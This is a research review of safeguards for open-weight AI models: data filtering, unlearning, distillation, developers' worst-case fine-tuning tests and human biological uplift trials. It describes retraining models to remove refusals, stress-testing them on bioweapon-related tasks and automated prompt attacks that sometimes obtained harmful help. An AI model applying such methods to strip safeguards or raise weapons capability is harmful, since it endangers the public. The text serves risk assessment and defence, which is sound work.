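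Dangerous facts can also appear in passing in documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered out individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

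The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and wrote nonsense when asked about health, with one describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their biology scores also fell slightly, so the filter removed some legitimate biology knowledge. They were easier to train to refuse medical questions, probably because a model can easily distinguish material it was trained on from other material. Developers can therefore combine data filtering with refusal training.

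The two studies disagree about how well document filtering withstands retraining. Rathi and Radford needed only 1.5 times as much text to restore medical knowledge to a document-filtered model as to one that had unlearned medicine, but 13 times as much for a token-filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage for document filtering, though over a different method of suppressing knowledge. They also filtered a narrower subject and deliberately erred toward removing too much. Medicine comes up in all kinds of writing, so removing the mainly medical documents leaves a good deal of medical text behind.

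Evidence on larger models is mixed. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering suppressed medical knowledge more effectively as models grew, but larger filtered models needed less retraining, relative to the length of their original training, to match unfiltered ones. Unlearning weakened faster with size than filtering did, so filtering remained harder to undo. The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models.

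#### What filtering fails to stop

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them if someone supplies them. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. This gap is serious because many models can now search the web. Adding circuit breaking to filtering made the models much worse at using such passages, so the two safeguards complement each other. No combination withstood a tester who could both retrain the model and supply the information.

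The gap may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage can read it without a model's help. O'Brien and colleagues expect limited uplift in such cases. But finding and understanding the right passage takes skill, and Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do. The same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still reduce the help a model with web access can give. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

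Filtering also appears to remove knowledge but not general tendencies. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text from pretraining data sometimes makes a model easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be offensive or comply with a harmful request without precise facts, and that it may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. Technical facts, by contrast, come from a small share of documents, which a developer can find and remove.

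### Why OpenAI's filtering made no visible difference

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss-120b seems to contradict these results. The company screened the model's pretraining data for hazardous material, using filters it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. They expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology when neither model refused to answer, but its biology performance was roughly in line with its general ability.

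The most likely reason is that the company removed too little. If a fact appears in a hundred documents, removing a random half still leaves about fifty, and a large model may need only a few to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the subject and accepted losing many harmless ones. Gpt-oss-120b is also about 17 times the size of their models, and larger models tend to learn more from each example. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

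The comparison was also less exact than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models differed only in their training text. OpenAI trained gpt-oss and o4-mini as separate products, so other differences between them may have hidden a modest effect. A reasoning model may also be able to work out some of the missing facts from the general biology left in its training data. The *Deep Ignorance* models had no training in reasoning, so their results cannot rule this out. Casper and colleagues add that developers rarely publish how much they filtered, which makes precise comparison difficult.

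Wallace and colleagues suggest that if cutting the biology data did not noticeably weaken the model, someone trying to misuse it may gain little by training it on more such data.

The two studies are compatible if thorough filtering works on small models and light filtering does not work on large ones. Neither study tested thorough filtering on a large reasoning model, the case that matters most for release decisions.

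### Distilling from a model that has unlearned something

Filtering requires the developer to decide what to remove before pretraining and then sort the entire collection. Lee and colleagues found that distillation can provide similar protection later. They trained a student model with random initial weights to reproduce the outputs of their English-only model. When they then taught the student Korean, it learned about as slowly as its teacher. Unlike the formerly bilingual model, it had no hidden knowledge of Korean to recover.

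The researchers then replaced this ideal teacher with one that had learned the subject and then unlearned it. The teacher relearned the subject quickly, but the students distilled from it were much slower, and some were nearly as slow as a model that had never seen the material. The students had learned the teacher's behavior without the knowledge still hidden in its weights.

The protection distillation gives depends on how well the teacher has unlearned the subject. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 1.3% on those it was supposed to lose. Another left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distilling from that teacher gave less protection.

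Training a blank student is almost as expensive as pretraining a new model. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost by starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_teacher + αβN

Here θ stands for a model's weights, N is random noise and β sets its strength. α determines how much of the teacher the student keeps. When α is 0, the student is an exact copy, including the teacher's hidden knowledge, and as α approaches 1, it becomes nearly blank. Distillation then repairs the student's useful abilities. The more damage the researchers did, the longer the repair took and the better the student resisted relearning. At the strongest setting, the student matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

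Most of this evidence comes from very small models and artificial subjects. In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues applied the method to a two-billion-parameter Google model and measured its weapons-related knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The method again slowed relearning, but the model's score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell by 4.88%, and several rival methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the loss to too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A company with more computing power might do better, and one that already plans to distil a smaller model would pay little extra to make the original model unlearn the hazardous subject first.

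### Passing on safety learned in pretraining

Developers can also use pretraining to teach safe behaviour, for example by rewriting risky documents as refusals or as explanations of why something is harmful. A model trained this way keeps its safety better during later training, but it is expensive to make and may be weaker in other ways. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested whether the resilience of one such model, with 1.7 billion parameters, could be transferred to an ordinary model.

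Instead of training the student on the teacher's text, as DeepSeek did, Shang and colleagues had the student write its own responses and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. For a given response, this minimises

L = Σₗ Σᵥ pₗ(v) log[pₗ(v) / qₗ(v)]

where pₗ(v) and qₗ(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v at position l. The total is zero when they agree everywhere. Because the text is the student's own, training can correct mistakes that would never occur in text written by the teacher.

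The researchers then trained each model further on school mathematics and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. All the models in the table had also received ordinary safety training. General ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, taken before the mathematics training.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
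| Safety-pretrained model | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Ordinary model, no distillation | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student corrected on its own responses by an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| Student trained on the safety-pretrained teacher's responses | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student corrected on its own responses by the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

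The student that copied the safety-pretrained teacher's responses was almost as safe as the teacher at first, but after modification it was no safer than an undistilled model. A good safety score at release is therefore poor evidence that the safety will last. The teacher passed on much of its resilience only when it was used to correct the student's own responses, and this method did not pass on its weakness in general ability.

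The benefit was smaller when the student came from another model family. After the mathematics training, a three-billion-parameter Llama student answered 11.6% of harmful requests, compared with 18.7% for the same model without distillation. An eight-billion-parameter student answered 11.9%, compared with 16.7% without distillation.

The method's limits were clearer under deliberate misuse. The student's advantage shrank as Shang and colleagues added harmful examples to the later training, and it disappeared once they made up 20% of the data. At that level, the teacher was still much safer than the student. The method mainly helps people who adapt a model for innocent purposes and would otherwise weaken its safeguards by accident.

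Shang and colleagues also tried to remove knowledge from a model through distillation. The teacher was one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, and the seven-billion-parameter student already had the knowledge the teacher lacked. After distillation, the student answered 31.3% of the biology questions correctly, and further training in mathematics raised this only to 32.0%. With standard unlearning, the score started lower, at 28.1%, but rose to 36.3% after the mathematics training.

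This is promising, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. The bilingual model in Lee and colleagues' experiment had also learned to behave like an ignorant one, but its knowledge returned quickly when they trained it on the missing subject. Shang and colleagues retrained their student only on mathematics, which leaves the harder test of training it on what it appears not to know.

### What a distillate inherits from an unfiltered teacher

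A distillate can get hazardous knowledge from its starting model or from the teacher's text. For the R1 distillates, the starting model is probably the main source. Qwen and Llama had already learned from vast amounts of general text, while R1's examples were far fewer and were mostly reasoning problems. DeepSeek also started with intact copies of these models, so its distillation lacked the protective effect that Lee and colleagues got by distilling into blank or damaged students. Filtering R1's own pretraining data would have made little difference to what Qwen and Llama already knew.

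The teacher matters more if the starting model's pretraining data was thoroughly filtered, because an unfiltered teacher's solutions could reintroduce the missing facts. The developer would then have to filter the solutions as carefully as the pretraining data. This should be manageable, since there are far fewer solutions to filter and the developer chooses the problems. Solutions in mathematics and coding are unlikely to contain much dangerous biology. But the experiments with AI agents showed that screening may not be enough. None of the filtering studies described here trained a filtered student on an unfiltered teacher's solutions.

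Training a student on solutions screened of all hazardous information would still improve its reasoning. Filtered models can already use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt, and a student that reasons better could probably use it more effectively. Distillation might therefore make filtering less protective even if it adds no dangerous facts.

### Whether a higher cost keeps anyone out

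One objection to all these safeguards is that a person with the weights can keep training until the protection fails. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. If computing were the only expense, even the most durable safeguard they tested would deter hardly anyone.

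Computing may not be the main expense, however. To give a model knowledge it never had, a misuser needs training material that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research collection they used, along with related material and tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce, although its contents are fairly harmless. They expect truly dangerous material to require scarcer expertise. Wallace and colleagues also judged that a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of the biology data they used in their tests.

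The best argument for filtering is that novices, who would gain most from an unguarded model, are the least able to restore what the filter removed. People with the expertise to teach a model dangerous biology have less need of its help. The argument is still untested, because researchers don't know how good the material has to be for retraining to work.

Refusal training offers no comparable barrier, because the model already has the knowledge that a misuser would otherwise have to supply. One skilled person can also remove the refusals for everyone by publishing the modified weights. Many people have innocent reasons to do this, such as frustration with a model that refuses harmless questions. Fewer have a reason to restore dangerous biological knowledge to a filtered model and share the result, although a virology laboratory might do so while adapting the model for legitimate research.

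Like marginal risk, the protection from filtering also depends on what other developers publish. If a comparable unfiltered model can be downloaded, people can use that instead, however well the filtered model resists retraining. Filtering therefore helps most when the model would otherwise have more hazardous knowledge than any other open-weight model.

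## Developers' worst-case tests before release

Testing an open-weight model in its published form can badly understate its abilities. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on long-form questions about planning a biological attack because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers did their best to make it dangerous, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Part of the increase came from new ability and part from knowledge the model had previously refused to share.

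It therefore makes sense to judge an open-weight model by what it can do once its safeguards are gone. Developers can test this before release through worst-case fine-tuning, in which they try to get from the model whatever a determined misuser could. Wallace and colleagues, who ran the gpt-oss tests, call it malicious fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such tests a necessary step before an open-weight release and says they should cover every kind of change a later user could make, including distilling the model into another one. The argument for these tests is that the alternatives are weak. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), technical safeguards for open-weight models are still immature.

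### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's study, published on 5 August 2025, was the first detailed public account of a worst-case test. Wallace and colleagues imagined someone who wanted to misuse the model and had technical skill, good computing infrastructure, the ability to collect relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This person could not build a comparable model from scratch but could retrain a finished one extensively. The researchers used OpenAI's most effective in-house methods to imitate such a person. They described the procedure only in outline and kept the modified weights private.

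Few attackers have a million dollars to spend on computing, but one well-funded group could modify the model and publish the result for people with no skill. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat.

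The researchers ran four biology tests of their own, covering the planning questions, practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, mistakes in laboratory procedures, and experiments that had gone wrong. For the last test, specialists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves and that a model could not find online. Twelve scientists with doctorates took the same test for comparison. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. Most of the questions were harmless in themselves but measured skills that an attacker would also need.

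The main closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical know-how and scored lower on the other three in-house tests. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an updated version of R1, with web access. Among open-weight models, it was level with Kimi K2 on practical know-how, slightly ahead of R1-0528 at finding mistakes, and too close to its rivals to separate on the planning questions. It was clearly the best of them only on the test of failed experiments. In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 or level with it.

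Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability to what open-weight models already offered, without substantially advancing it. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. In a 2026 conference version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues wrote instead that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited. This claim about harm is stronger, because the tests measured what the model could do, not what people would do with it.

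Models can be capable even when their marginal risk is low. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best open and closed models came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on the test of practical know-how.

#### Which way the comparison leans

OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss retrained to be as dangerous as possible with rival open-weight models that nobody had retrained for that purpose. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, because similar effort might have closed the gap between R1-0528 and gpt-oss. The bias therefore strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk. However, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, the study understates what the rival models could do if retrained for misuse. It therefore also understates the risk that already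 existed.

The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret because the researchers used a version of o3 that does not refuse, as a stand-in for what a misuser could get by tricking the hosted model. If OpenAI's filters and account bans stop many such attempts, publishing a model almost as capable as o3 adds more risk than the small gap in scores suggests. The scores also do not measure how easy a model is to run and modify, which the researchers accept could matter.

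The study may not have found the worst case either. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why someone misusing the model might get better results than they did, including the modest amount of specialist data they had collected and the simple tools they gave the model. They also could not rely on OpenAI's data filtering to limit misuse, because it had made no visible difference.

### What METR's review changed

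METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss. OpenAI asked only for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was wise. It made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, and METR counted eight.

Several changes concerned the test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. An early version had overstated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. It also strengthened its worst-case attempt in this area. METR had stressed this test because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on the other three biology tests it considered. Because o3 was so capable, scoring below it is less reassuring.

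OpenAI also described the kind of misuser it had in mind and reported results for a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests but had no extra training in biology. These results help readers distinguish the model's existing abilities from those added by the extra training. But OpenAI adopted only two of METR's six suggestions for further tests and did not adopt the one safeguard METR proposed.

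The most important disagreement was over what counts as High capability. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides this holistically. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model was to the threshold for High capability. This problem is common among developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it assessed below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify.

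METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published paper. The review did not cover malicious users with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or legitimate users who might make the model more dangerous by accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

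### Inkling and Beam

Two American start-ups have since published their own assessments. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, according to Krywko. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company describes training versions of Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and other subjects. It found that the modified models provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight ones.

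This test is weaker than OpenAI's in two respects. Thinking Machines describes training the models to comply but not training them to be better at biology, so the test measured little beyond the loss of refusals. The essay also gives no scores, so readers cannot judge how close the comparison was. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release, and none found that it would meaningfully raise real-world risk above that of existing open-weight models.

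The other company, Reflection AI, offers its Beam model to Western businesses and governments that cannot or do not want to use Chinese models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*). It published the weights on 16 October 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection AI, 2026), which describes the safety tests, is dated November, so outside experts could read it only after the weights were public and could no longer be recalled.

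Reflection assessed Beam under its own Open Safety Framework and gave it the rating "Limited" for biological weapons. The rating means that a model causes no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders, and no material expansion of the threats people face, relative to comparable open-weight models. The company compared Beam with 12 such models on four tests of biological knowledge from SecureBio:

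| Subject | Beam | Highest score of the 13 | Expert reference | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% | 8th |
| Advanced research problems | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Virology | 52.0% | 56.4% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Work with human pathogens | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) | 31% | 1st |

Beam outscored the expert reference on every test, and all 13 models did so on the pathogen test. Answering written questions is much easier than working in a laboratory, so these scores don't mean a novice with Beam could do what an expert can. The rating depends heavily on what Beam is compared with. Beam came first on the test closest to biological weapons but is still rated Limited, because four other models scored within a point of it.

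#### A trial with twenty people

Reflection also ran a small human trial, which comes closer to measuring uplift than any written test. It recruited 20 people without a scientific or technical education. Ten used an early version of Beam, and the other ten used Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using only the assigned model. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert scored the plans.

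The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. Eight people in the Kimi group and nine in the Beam group scored zero. Only three people scored above zero, so they could not have been split evenly between the groups. Reflection AI calls the result statistically inconclusive because the groups were so small that one person could change the average.

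The company nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group working without AI, so it could not measure uplift over other resources. Ten people are also too few to rule out rare successes. If one novice in ten could produce a good plan with a model, a group of ten would have about a 35% chance of including no one who could. The high-scoring Kimi user matters more than the group's median of zero, since the danger comes from the few who succeed.

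The slight safety advantage that Reflection sees for Beam could disappear if someone removed the model's refusals. Beam users may have scored lower partly because their model refused more often. On a separate set of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6% and Kimi K3 no more than 35.9%.

The report's safety chapter describes no worst-case fine-tuning, although Reflection recommends Beam as a base for further training. Reflection commissioned automated attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, which tried each task up to 200 times and obtained harmful biological help in fewer than half of the scenarios. Those attacks used only prompts, so they don't show what someone who retrains the model could get from it.

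### Models without a worst-case test

Other developers have published less. According to Wallace and colleagues, Google and Meta estimated the possible harm from the first Gemma models and Llama 3 by how often the published models refused unsafe requests. DeepSeek's safety tests of R1, described earlier, did not cover the six distilled models. Outsiders can do some of the missing testing, as the US standards agency NIST did when it evaluated Kimi K3, but tests done after publication can't inform the decision to publish.

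A worst-case test of one model may not cover the models made from it. OpenAI relied on its gpt-oss results when it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify content. In *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, OpenAI reasons that its earlier worst-case estimate still applies because it trained the new models from gpt-oss without adding biological or cybersecurity data. This reasoning is plausible for such a limited change, but it doesn't work for an R1 distillate, which combines the knowledge of a Qwen or Llama model with reasoning learned from R1. Neither a test of the starting model nor a test of R1 would show what that combination can do.

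Someone would have to test the distilled model itself, and a thorough test can cost more than making the model. OpenAI assumed that a misuser would have several times the $294,000 that DeepSeek spent on turning a base model into R1. A small team that distils a model cheaply is unlikely to spend a million dollars on trying to make it dangerous. For less money, the team could remove the model's refusals and measure its biological knowledge, which would reveal more than a refusal score. It could also rely on a larger developer's test of a stronger model, provided that its own model proved weaker than that one after its refusals were removed.

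### How small increases add up

OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Reflection all justified their releases mainly by arguing that they added little risk beyond that of models already available. This marginal risk can be small for every release while the total risk grows. A release rule that looks reasonable can allow this, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that 3% of novices who attempt a certain harmful task would succeed with the open-weight models already available. Eight companies then release new models one after another, each raising the success rate by 0.8 percentage points. All eight follow a rule that allows a release if it raises the rate by no more than one percentage point over existing open-weight models. The last column shows whether each release would also meet a fixed ceiling of 6%.

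| Release | Success rate before | Success rate after | Adds one point or less? | Below 6%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 3.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 2nd | 3.8% | 4.6% | Yes | Yes |
| 3rd | 4.6% | 5.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 4th | 5.4% | 6.2% | Yes | No |
| 8th | 8.6% | 9.4% | Yes | No |

Every release passes the marginal test, yet the number of people who would succeed out of 1,000 who tried rises from 30 to 94. With a fixed ceiling, the fourth company would have had to stop, even though its model added no more than the first one did.

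Human trials would probably miss the problem too. Researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.0% to 3.8% at the usual significance level. Each company could run a trial with a few hundred participants and honestly report no significant difference from the previous model. Detecting the whole rise from 3.0% to 9.4% would take only about 220 people per group. It would therefore help if developers also compared each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what people can do with the internet alone.

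Developers have already made something like this chain of comparisons. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models of mid-2025, and Thinking Machines compared Inkling with those available a year later. Reflection then included both gpt-oss-120b and Inkling among the models it compared Beam with. These comparisons don't prove that the risk has grown by a dangerous amount, but none of the three companies published an estimate of the total increase.

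Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of open releases could reach High capability without any single one making a clear leap, and they advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release by comparison with the previous one, since developers cannot withdraw weights if the total risk proves too high. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), companies or regulators need to set a stable level of tolerable risk before they can use marginal risk safely. Otherwise, risk may build up gradually without their noticing, a danger that both this report and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compare to a frog in slowly heating water.

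Comparing a model with those of competitors can also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Some company policies make this possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered Google DeepMind's score because its framework allows the company to justify a deployment by the marginal increase in risk relative to competitors.

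### Whether withholding a matched model helps

Developers can reply that withholding a model protects hardly anyone if an equally capable one is already available. Thinking Machines made this argument for Inkling, noting that people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous subjects and that defenders already had to deal with them. In the invented example, the eighth company could prevent a rise of 0.8 points by withholding its model, but it could not undo the 5.6 points the others had added. If a ninth company then published an equivalent model, the eighth would only have delayed the rise, and its users would have missed the benefits of the release in the meantime.

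This argument is good for a single developer deciding alone, provided that the models match, which is difficult to establish when only one of them has been through worst-case fine-tuning. It is much weaker for a developer whose model is ahead of the rest, since releasing that model sets a new baseline for all the others. Delaying release by even a few months can be useful if defenders use the time to prepare.

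Models with equal test scores can also differ in who can run them. If a distillate that runs on an ordinary computer matched the biology scores of a model that needs a rack of data-centre processors, a comparison of scores would put the distillate's marginal risk at zero, even though many more people could run it privately. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. This question matters even more for distillates, because developers make them largely so that more people can run them.

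One company may achieve little by holding back, but that does not answer the cumulative objection, because all eight companies together could have prevented the whole rise in risk by agreeing on a ceiling before the first release. Such a ceiling has to bind competitors as well, and it requires a measure of absolute risk, which none of these assessments provides.

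## Human trials of biological uplift

An uplift trial measures what people can do with a model's answers, which written tests of the model do not. Some participants get a model and others get only the internet, and both groups do the same work. Trials so far have found large gains on computer-based biology problems and small or uncertain gains in the laboratory. None has tested a distilled reasoning model with its safeguards removed, so the evidence about such models is indirect.

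### How an uplift trial works

Most trials recruit novices, because a model that could replace years of training would greatly increase the number of people able to do harm. Researchers differ on who counts as a novice, and the definition can affect the result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies.

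Researchers usually assign participants to the two groups at random, so that differences in talent and motivation tend to even out. The control group may search the web, read papers and watch videos, but may not use AI. That rule is harder to enforce now that search engines show AI-written summaries. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI tools, email and messaging on participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 people in their control group still reported using AI occasionally. Such use makes the groups more alike and lowers the measured uplift.

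Computer-based trials usually score participants on correct answers or on experts' ratings of their plans, while laboratory trials score them on physical results that an instrument can check. Physical results are better evidence of skill, but researchers can only ask for harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

If a model refuses to answer, its users may do no better than the control group, and the trial will show no uplift even if the model has the relevant knowledge. That may be a fair result for a hosted model, since the public gets the refusals too, but it is misleading for an open-weight model, whose users can remove the refusals. A trial meant to inform an open release therefore needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

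*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the term presupposes an improvement that some trials do not find.

### The first trials

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) describe an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which 15 teams played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and 11 also had one of two language models from summer 2023. They had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Experts rated each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the two ratings:

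viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This penalises a plan that is strong on only one side. Ratings of 9 and 1 give a viability of 3, whereas an ordinary average would give 5.

Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model. But with four control teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The researchers thought that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a model.

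OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Each participant completed five written tasks in a session of up to five hours. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and the trial was so small that it could detect only very large effects.

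The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests, while the students used the ordinary version. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their training, the lack of refusals, or both. OpenAI lists the research version as one possible reason its results looked slightly more worrying than RAND's. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either study as conclusive.

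By 2025, planning trials had begun to give different results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude 4 models with safeguards removed scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

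Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its best model, with additional filters because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 for the same reason.

### Large gains at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. In the study, 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using several leading models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one longer task, with or without models.

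The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is accuracy with models and p₀ is accuracy without them. Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large gain, but novices with models still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

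On some tests, novices using models outscored experts. In virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. On questions about human pathogens, the three scores were 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%. The experts had at most half an hour per question, which may make the novices look better by comparison.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Participants evidently missed some of the available help by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers.

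The models brought no benefit on one long virology task, where participants scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Everyone had been given the most important paper, and the researchers suspect that finding it would otherwise have been the hardest part. The task is a poor test because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused. Still, the result raises the possibility that much of the models' value lay in locating information.

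Almost 90% of the participants who had access to models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse, but some participants may have had no difficulty because their questions looked harmless. If hosted models answer such questions freely, the marginal risk of an open-weight model without safeguards is small for this kind of task.

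### Small gains at the bench

Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people in 2024 and saw no uplift. Everyone, including the people without a model, did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, so there was little room for a model to help.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reported a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, at least three of the four who succeeded would have been in the model group by chance about 26% of the time.

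After a second attempt, four people in the model group had finished. The paper reports three for the control group, but its own description of both attempts accounts for only two people. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The researchers treat the pilot as a test of whether such studies are feasible, not as an estimate of uplift.

Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks based on a workflow for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions.

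Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three of the workflow's core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, which was just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap in this task was larger and statistically significant.

So few people finished that the main comparison reveals little. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. After the trial, they therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI making success less likely) to 2.62.

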